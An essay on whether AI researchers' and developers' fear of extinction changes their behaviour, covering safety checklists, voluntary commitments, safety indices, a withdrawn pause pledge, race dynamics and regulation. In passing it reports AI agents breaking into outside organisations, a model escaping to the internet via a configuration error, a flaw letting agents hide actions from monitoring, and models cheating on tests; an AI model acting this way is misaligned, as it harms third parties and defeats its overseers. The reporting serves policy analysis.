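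Some of the "yes" answers are misleading too. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that cited their "Limitations" section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical problems. Authors may have a reason to answer "yes" if they can. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examined an earlier reproducibility checklist across 10,405 submissions and found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. That checklist required authors to say whether they had included each piece of information, but not to include it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found a similar link between "yes" answers and acceptance at NeurIPS in 2019. Careful authors may simply write better papers, so the checklist needn't have caused the acceptances. Only 34% of those asked about the NeurIPS checklist found the answers useful for evaluating a submission.

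The checklists are more relevant than the behaviour of philosophers because they show how machine learning researchers respond to a real norm. But filling in a form before a deadline is very different from delaying a launch, and the forms contain no information about researchers' beliefs. A researcher who fears extinction might describe her work's risks carefully, or she might leave the box empty because the paper has nothing to do with extinction.

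Filling this gap would be fairly easy. Investigators could ask researchers about AI risk and about the norm itself several months before a conference, get their permission to link the answers to their next paper, and have someone who hadn't seen the answers grade the paper's checklist. About 270 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, and ESPAI has had many times that number of respondents.

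### What developers do inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers didn't see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work. More recent studies describe much wider awareness, along with specialist jobs and regular procedures. But Deng and colleagues report that people who recognise these values don't always prioritise them in their daily work.

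Rules and employers seem to have caused some of the change. European developers often said they had learned about responsible AI from data protection law, while many in the United States and Britain first took notice when their companies introduced policies. Privacy, the area with the most established law, ranked first in all four surveys that compared concerns. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets, which has kept people doing it despite the effort.

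Requiring employees to do something isn't always enough to get it done. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff qualified to do it. In the theory of planned behaviour, this means employees faced social pressure to do the testing but lacked control over whether they could.

Deng and colleagues rely mostly on what developers say about themselves. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, whose practices fall within the review's subject, although they are frank about the industry's failures. The studies deal mainly with present harms such as bias, so they can't show whether fear of extinction changes how anyone behaves.

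*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a survey of product managers, who decide what a team builds and when it launches. About 80% of respondents said they had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice when working with generative AI.

| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
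| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar steps | 30.7% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing | 14.2% |

Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, was the least common practice, at 14.2%. It is also the practice most like the tests that frontier developers promise to run. Taking a course is easier and can't produce a result that stops a launch. Some managers may not have needed adversarial testing or may have left it to engineers, so not doing it wasn't necessarily a failure. Still, the headline figure of 80% is self-reported, and it would give anyone interested in testing far too favorable an impression of adherence.

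### Carrying on after answering 10%

About half of ESPAI's respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, yet presumably most of them still work in AI. For many, this isn't inconsistent. A researcher who trains models to read X-rays may think that her work doesn't add to the danger. Others may consider the risk worth taking, since most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. It is harder to explain why people who think the risk is too high keep helping to make frontier systems more capable. Jacob Coxon instead resigned from Anthropic.

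Perhaps researchers came up with their risk estimates for a pollster and never used them again, so the estimates don't guide their actions. To test this, pollsters could ask the same people twice, several months apart and in different formats. If someone's answer fell from 10% to 1 in 100,000 when the format changed, it would be a mistake to treat either figure as the belief she acts on. If her estimates were stable and predicted other choices that required sacrifice, such as changing her research topic, that would count against this explanation.

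Other researchers may believe that their presence makes the outcome safer. If a careful engineer leaves, her replacement may be less careful, and she loses her say over what the company tests. This belief could well be true for someone with real influence over safety, but it is also convenient for anyone with an interesting, well-paid job. Schwitzgebel and Rust describe a "rationalization view", in which people's moral opinions shift to match their behaviour instead of guiding it.

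Investigators could look for rationalisation by asking doctoral students, before they receive job offers, whether employees can make an AI company safer from within, and asking again a year after some of them have joined one. If those who joined had become much more confident than those who hadn't, rationalisation would be one explanation, but they might also have learned something about how companies work. The investigators would need to check whether the new employees could point to a test the company ran, or a launch it delayed, because of them. Investigators could also study reassignments, since a researcher who stays only to reduce the risk should want to leave, or at least move again, if her company transfers her to a job with no influence over safety.

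The remaining explanation is that researchers think they can't change the outcome. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes a worry among developers that safety work slows a project, so groups that ignore the risk will reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply. A researcher who believes this may think that following a safety rule, or resigning, would only help a less careful rival.

Suppose 5,000 researchers could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% by all stopping work. If each contributed equally, one person stopping would lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A researcher who accepted these numbers couldn't excuse continuing to work by saying that her share was small. She would have a better excuse if her company could replace her within a month or a rival would do the same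 work, because her share might then be close to zero.

If a lack of power holds researchers back, they should act differently when they get some. A pledge that takes effect only if most researchers at every leading company sign it could test this. They might promise, for example, not to work on a model that has missed its safety tests. Nobody who signed would have to act alone or give an advantage to a rival. If researchers with high risk estimates signed and kept the pledge much more often than their colleagues, that would suggest that their beliefs had mattered all along and that they had lacked a useful way to act on them. If they signed no more often, the 10% would look more like a survey answer that had little effect on their behavior. The pledge would have to be real, because a hypothetical one would measure only their intentions.

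## Whether companies whose leaders fear AI keep their safety promises

Chief executives have more control over launch dates than their engineers do, so AI companies offer a rough test of whether fear of AI changes what people do when they have power. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Their companies have made public promises about safety, and outsiders have scored how well these companies and their rivals kept their promises.

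### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find dangerous flaws, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

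Many of the promises were vague, so scoring them took a lot of judgement. One was to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and gave the point only to Google and Inflection. Two scorers working separately agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, though random yes-or-no scoring would have produced agreement on about half. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on a final score.

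A company can also score zero without breaking a promise if it published no evidence, since the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. This matters most for weight security, where eleven companies scored zero, because describing defences in full would help thieves. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven companies on zero and none meeting all three indicators, the average couldn't exceed 20.8%.

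Other points were too easy to get. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the four indicators on labelling such content, which were worth 13 percentage points. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise had changed what a company did. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

### Promises made in Seoul

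At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

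The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, checked whether they had kept this one when the deadline came. It found that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil at least one part, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Counting one missed part as a failure is a strict standard, and the project's founder described the grades as one opinionated assessment.

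METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments without publishing a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done the easy part of what they promised by publishing safety frameworks. It is much harder for outsiders to verify that a company would hold back a dangerous model, because the company decides what counts as too dangerous and usually does the testing too.

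### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Seven reviewers award grades from A to F based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index covers safety practices in general, so a company can lose marks without breaking a promise.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The companies did worst in existential safety, which includes their plans for controlling very advanced AI. None got above a D+ there, and six of the nine failed.

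The seven reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, proposed the 2023 extinction statement. The institute also takes a side, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction from AI would have little reason to accept the existential safety grades.

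Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. They may be the safest, but answering also let them supply evidence that the others didn't.

### Signers and non-signers

The table covers the nine companies in the index, plus Microsoft and Amazon, two large developers with White House scores. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis appear to be the only chief executives of these companies who signed the 2023 statement.

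| Company | Leader signed in 2023 | White House score | Index score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | Yes | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | No | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | No | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | No | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | No | Not scored | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not scored | 0.87 (D-) |
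| xAI | No | Not scored | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | Not scored | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | 0.33 (F) |

The signers' companies score higher on both measures. Six companies in the table have White House scores, and all six belong to an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum. The three signers' companies average 80% and the other three 69%, a gap of about three of the 30 indicators. In the index, the signers' companies hold the top three of nine places. If signing were unrelated to the grades, the chance of that would be 1 in 84.

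Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are many others. The signers run three of the richest and most closely watched AI companies, which have large safety teams and regularly publish documents that score well. Meta, a wealthy American developer whose leader didn't sign, is the closest to a fair comparison. It does worse on both measures, but it is only one company.

The result also depends on who counts as worried. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, didn't sign the extinction statement, but two months earlier he had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. If he counts, the worried leaders' companies come first, second, third and seventh in the index, and a random ranking would be at least that favourable one time in 18. Google is also ambiguous, because Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Google as a whole made the White House promises.

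Comparing leaders' beliefs with their companies' index scores is also somewhat circular, because the index marks companies partly on how seriously they take existential risk. Its reviewers criticise Mistral's leaders for downplaying that risk. The comparison will therefore make belief and conduct look more closely related than they are.

Testing the models avoids this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests how models behave. In its 25 scenarios for catching models that cheat to score well, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's latest models 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models came first on a different test, resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Results vary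 so much within one company that a leader's signature is a poor guide to them.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

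Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and provisions for outside review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in the July version. According to Prothom Alo, the company argued that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall.

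People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

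Karnofsky is right that the policy contained a way out. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the most likely reason was always that a rival would carry on. If the company can withdraw the pledge for that reason, the pledge gives outsiders little assurance in the situation they were worried about.

This is also a problem for anyone who scores companies on the promises they keep. A company that keeps eight of its ten promises can raise its score from 80% to 100% by withdrawing the other two, without changing anything it does. The index avoids this problem by judging companies against fixed standards, and it recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

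The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Leaders of all four companies except Meta signed the extinction statement, so having leaders who fear AI did not stop companies from weakening or dropping these pledges. This doesn't show that the signers' companies are less reliable than their rivals, since a company such as DeepSeek, which has never published a safety framework, has no such pledge to weaken.

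The new policy contains promises that outsiders can check, but the early ones were easy to meet. In April, Anthropic said it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Later that month, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside review of its risk reports. This power could become a more serious check if the trust uses it.

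Stuart Russell, another of the index's reviewers, says companies now plan to release new systems even when it is demonstrably unsafe. The withdrawal of a pledge to pause is not enough to show this, because a company can still decide to pause without having promised to. Two of the companies decided to pause within a few months.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's first pause came in August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and moved resources into safety.

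The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own systems. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

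In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research describe another weakness they had found earlier in the year, one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

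OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Zvi notes that the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. The new model's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests is a good sign, but those tests don't directly measure whether a model stays within its limits when it has real access to a company's computers.

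In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions count against the view that companies will never accept a delay for the sake of safety. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The disadvantage may have been smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI was already short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the pause, the shortage had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI could use some of the idle training computers to serve customers, the pause didn't waste all of their capacity.

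A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would also stop after a break-in, so the pauses are weak evidence that fear of extinction guides a company's conduct. The pledge that Anthropic dropped was meant to apply earlier, after a test had found a danger but before anyone had been harmed. OpenAI came closer to that when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to internal test results, though it did so during a series of public incidents.

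Anthropic's decision of 30 November is the best evidence of restraint so far. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January. Amodei said the six extra weeks were a precaution and not a response to a security problem. The company is using them to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect model weights.

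Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so the delay risked disappointing new investors. But the company chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is short compared with the years that some critics think safety work needs. An outsider could also struggle to tell whether the delay was a precaution or the schedule had slipped for other reasons.

### A race that neither company wants

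The companies' leaders may have been sincerely afraid of AI even though the companies retreated from their pause pledges. Consider two hypothetical companies, North and South, that both fear catastrophe and must each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company overall, including profit, influence and the danger of disaster. North's number comes first.

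| | South slows | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North slows** | 4, 4 | −4, 6 |
| **North races** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If South slows, North gets 4 by slowing and 6 by racing. If South races, North gets −4 by slowing and 0 by racing. Racing is therefore better for North whatever South does, and the same is true for South. Both race and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

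A company that fears catastrophe can still get 6 points for racing alone if it gains more from taking the lead than it loses from the added risk. One way to produce these numbers is to start with the 4 points that each company gets when both slow. Each company that races makes catastrophe more likely, which takes 2 points from both. A company that races alone also gains 4 points from taking the lead, and its rival loses another 6 for falling behind. If both race, neither gets ahead, and each ends with 0 after losing 2 points for its own racing and 2 for its rival's.

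Fear is already part of the calculation, but it is too weak to outweigh the competition, and a sincerely worried leader can become more worried without acting differently. If both leaders became more frightened, so that each company's racing took 5 points from both of them instead of 2, racing alone would give North 3 points, less than the 4 it would get if both slowed. North would then slow if it trusted South to slow. If it expected South to race, it would still race, because racing would give it −6 and slowing would give it −7. North would slow regardless of what South did only if the loss from each company's racing rose above 6 points.

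The companies' recent offers fit this pattern. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause. But each offer depends on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. The offers don't define what would trigger or end a pause. In September, Altman likewise told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

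The game predicts that no company will slow down alone, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so for a few weeks at a time. Real companies can choose a short delay, which hurts them far less than falling behind permanently, and a public break-in makes it more damaging to carry on. There are also more than two companies, which makes restraint harder because one company that refuses to slow down can spoil an agreement among the rest.

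### The argument for staying in the race

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He therefore thinks a careful company that stays in the race can make the whole industry safer by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice.

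He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI's defence puts more weight on competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman write that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. They also want countries to develop the most capable systems for their own security. On this view, power would end up in fewer hands if a single cautious developer dropped out.

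Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race on safety, and that this encourages its rivals to join both races. That is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are far from adequate, as he thinks they are. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

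There is some evidence that good practices spread. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and those frameworks later served as a basis for laws. But if Anthropic's example persuaded others to promise restraint, its decision to drop the pause pledge may have made it easier for them to drop their own promises. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the claim that its presence reduces the overall risk is a judgement by people who have a large stake in it being true.

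### What would change the payoffs

A penalty for racing would change the companies' incentives even if their leaders' fear of AI stayed the same. In the original table, a penalty of 3 points would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 6 to 3, so each company would slow if it expected the other to. If it expected the other to race, it would still race, because racing would give it −3 and slowing would give it −4. A penalty of 5 points would make slowing the better choice in both cases.

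Repeated decisions can help too. Suppose the companies choose again every quarter and each can see what the other did. A company that breaks an agreement to slow gains 2 points in the first quarter, when it gets 6 instead of 4. If its rival then races as well, it loses 4 points in every later quarter. Breaking the agreement therefore leaves the company worse off if the rival notices soon and the game continues. But if a company believes that whoever reaches superintelligence this year will win for good, future punishment won't deter it.

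Both remedies depend on checking what rivals do. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In its November essay, it proposes that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, using perplexity, a measure based on how well a model predicts text, and other tests. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay names no one to verify compliance and specifies no consequence for a breach. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

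An agreement like that would barely change the numbers in the table. North could sign it, race in secret and still hope to get 6. Amodei's plan would change the numbers more because it would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release.

Damage to a company's reputation is a weaker penalty, but it is available now. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety, by making companies' practices easy to compare. Amodei's story about recruits suggests that this pressure can work when skilled people care about safety and have several job offers. But four companies in the index still weakened their pause pledges, so for that promise at least, the risk of falling behind outweighed the embarrassment.

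## How much say researchers should have in enforcing safety rules

When embarrassment isn't enough to make developers follow safety rules, somebody has to check what they do and penalise breaches. Machine learning researchers already help with this as reviewers, employees, auditors and government advisers, though they have much more influence in some of these jobs than in others.

### Where researchers' opinions enter

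Peer review gives researchers the most control over enforcement. They write a conference's rules, judge each other's papers and can reject them on ethical grounds, as NeurIPS did with four papers in 2020. But the only penalty is rejection, which matters little to a company that keeps its most advanced work secret.

Inside a company, managers decide how to apply the safety policy, and a researcher who thinks they are wrong can complain, refuse or resign. Whistleblower laws make it safer to complain. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under such a law, an employee can start an inquiry by raising a concern but doesn't decide what is done about it.

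Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. It was the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety plans, but before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers were following their plans.

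The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A researcher on an audit team would judge whether the company had followed its own framework, but would have no say over whether the framework was strict enough.

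The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Its AI Office supervises those models with advice from sixty independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission appointed the experts on 1 June 2026, and they can issue "qualified alerts" about systemic risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

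The US government relies on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a nonbinding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. TVW describes another arrangement, in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Researchers can advise on either arrangement, but companies have no legal duty to follow their advice.

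### Evidence, advice and veto

Researchers' opinions can serve as evidence about facts, such as whether a model could help a novice make a virus, and as advice on procedure, such as how to test for that ability and how long the test takes. A veto would give researchers much more power, because a rule would bind developers only if researchers accepted it.

The European panel offers evidence and advice, but the AI Office decides. Researchers come closer to having a veto over conference rules, since they can drop the rules they must follow. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statements with a checklist. An auditor who could stop an unsafe release wouldn't have a veto in this sense, because she would be applying a rule that a legislature had made.

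Researchers' technical knowledge is a good reason to use their opinions as evidence and advice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report what share of their research is done by AI systems, how those systems are supervised, and how spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems.

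The spending figures would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. If AI systems did all AI research and r were above 1, each improvement would expand the automated workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress would accelerate. If r were below 1, progress would gradually fade. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on limited data. A legislator without expert help probably wouldn't know to ask for these figures.

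Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or that auditors could work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could limit how much a model's capabilities may increase within a given period and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. None of these options requires giving researchers a veto. Chan and colleagues present them for policymakers to weigh against the drawbacks of delay, and warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

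Researchers at frontier developers may also see a danger before anyone else, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. That is a reason to let them raise an alarm, but not to let them decide what happens next. A false alarm under the European system would give the AI Office up to two weeks of unnecessary work, while a missed danger could do far more harm, so it makes sense to demand less proof from someone who raises an alarm than from a regulator who wants to shut down a project.

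The best argument for something like a veto is that people are more likely to obey rules they regard as legitimate. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed residents of Chicago and found that those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying the law more often. If AI researchers respond to safety rules in a similar way, rules they see as illegitimate will need more enforcement.

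But Tyler also found that people's view of an authority's legitimacy depended heavily on whether it treated them fairly and listened to them, not just on whether they got the result they wanted. A regulator can consult researchers, explain its decision and still overrule them. His evidence came from ordinary people's reports about themselves. In an AI company, the managers who set launch dates may affect compliance more than the researchers do.

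### Money and independence

The best-informed researchers often have a financial interest in the rules. The European panel addresses this by publishing members' declarations of interest and banning members from working for or having a contract with a provider of general-purpose models during their term. Members may still hope for a well-paid job with a provider later, and the ban excludes the people who know most about unreleased systems.

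Auditors can have both independence and access, but only if they don't depend too much on the company they audit. SB 315 requires developers to hire their own auditors, so an audit firm that wants next year's contract may have a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or by having a second team recheck a random sample of audits.

Researchers' financial interests are a stronger objection to some uses of their opinions than to others. If an OpenAI employee hands over logs of AI agents leaving their test environment, an investigator can check the logs without trusting her motives. Advice about a safe rate of progress is harder to check, so a regulator should look for people with different interests who give the same advice. Giving researchers a veto would be the most dangerous use, because they could block a rule that would cost them money.

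### The experts' record on AI progress

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
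|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 25% chance often happen, so no single row proves the experts wrong. The rows also aren't independent, since faster general progress would have raised all four results. Still, both groups erred in the same direction, and the superforecasters erred by more.

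The experts did better on AI questions, but they had no advantage across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple program that extrapolated the existing trend. The group's median was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason for a regulator to consult many people instead of one famous scientist. But accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so a regulator can't use it to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

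A more recent panel of experts also underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast. However, a reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so the five-year error reflects a difference of a few problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

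The panel's forecast from spring 2026 may also have been too low. Its experts predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was a task that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. That was 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

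Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions from 421 people, most of them junior. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for AI's score on a very difficult mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning research. But they underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when the result was 82%, and the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

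Researchers who fear AI can be good at predicting next year's benchmark results, which is some evidence that they understand the technology, but not that they are right about extinction. Within that group, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Most of the errors in this record were underestimates of what AI could do, so the record is an odd reason to ignore worried experts. A government that waited for the median expert to predict a dangerous capability might find that a company already had it. Rules that take effect when a model passes a measured threshold would be safer. Nobody would need to predict when that will happen, though researchers would still have to design the tests.

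### Whether a risk estimate can justify a rule

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state must be able to justify its restrictions to the public, so it shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, people who benefit from openly available models could fairly ask why they should give them up because of somebody's guess.

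Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that combine researchers' guesses about AI risk. Like Christiano, they think estimates of AI risk rest only on personal judgement. By contrast, car insurers can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and astronomers can justify one for a large asteroid impact with a physical model and records of smaller impacts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record could make up for the missing justification. They compare a hypothetical forecaster who always gives an event's true probability with one who does the same but never answers below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously and still have an excellent record.

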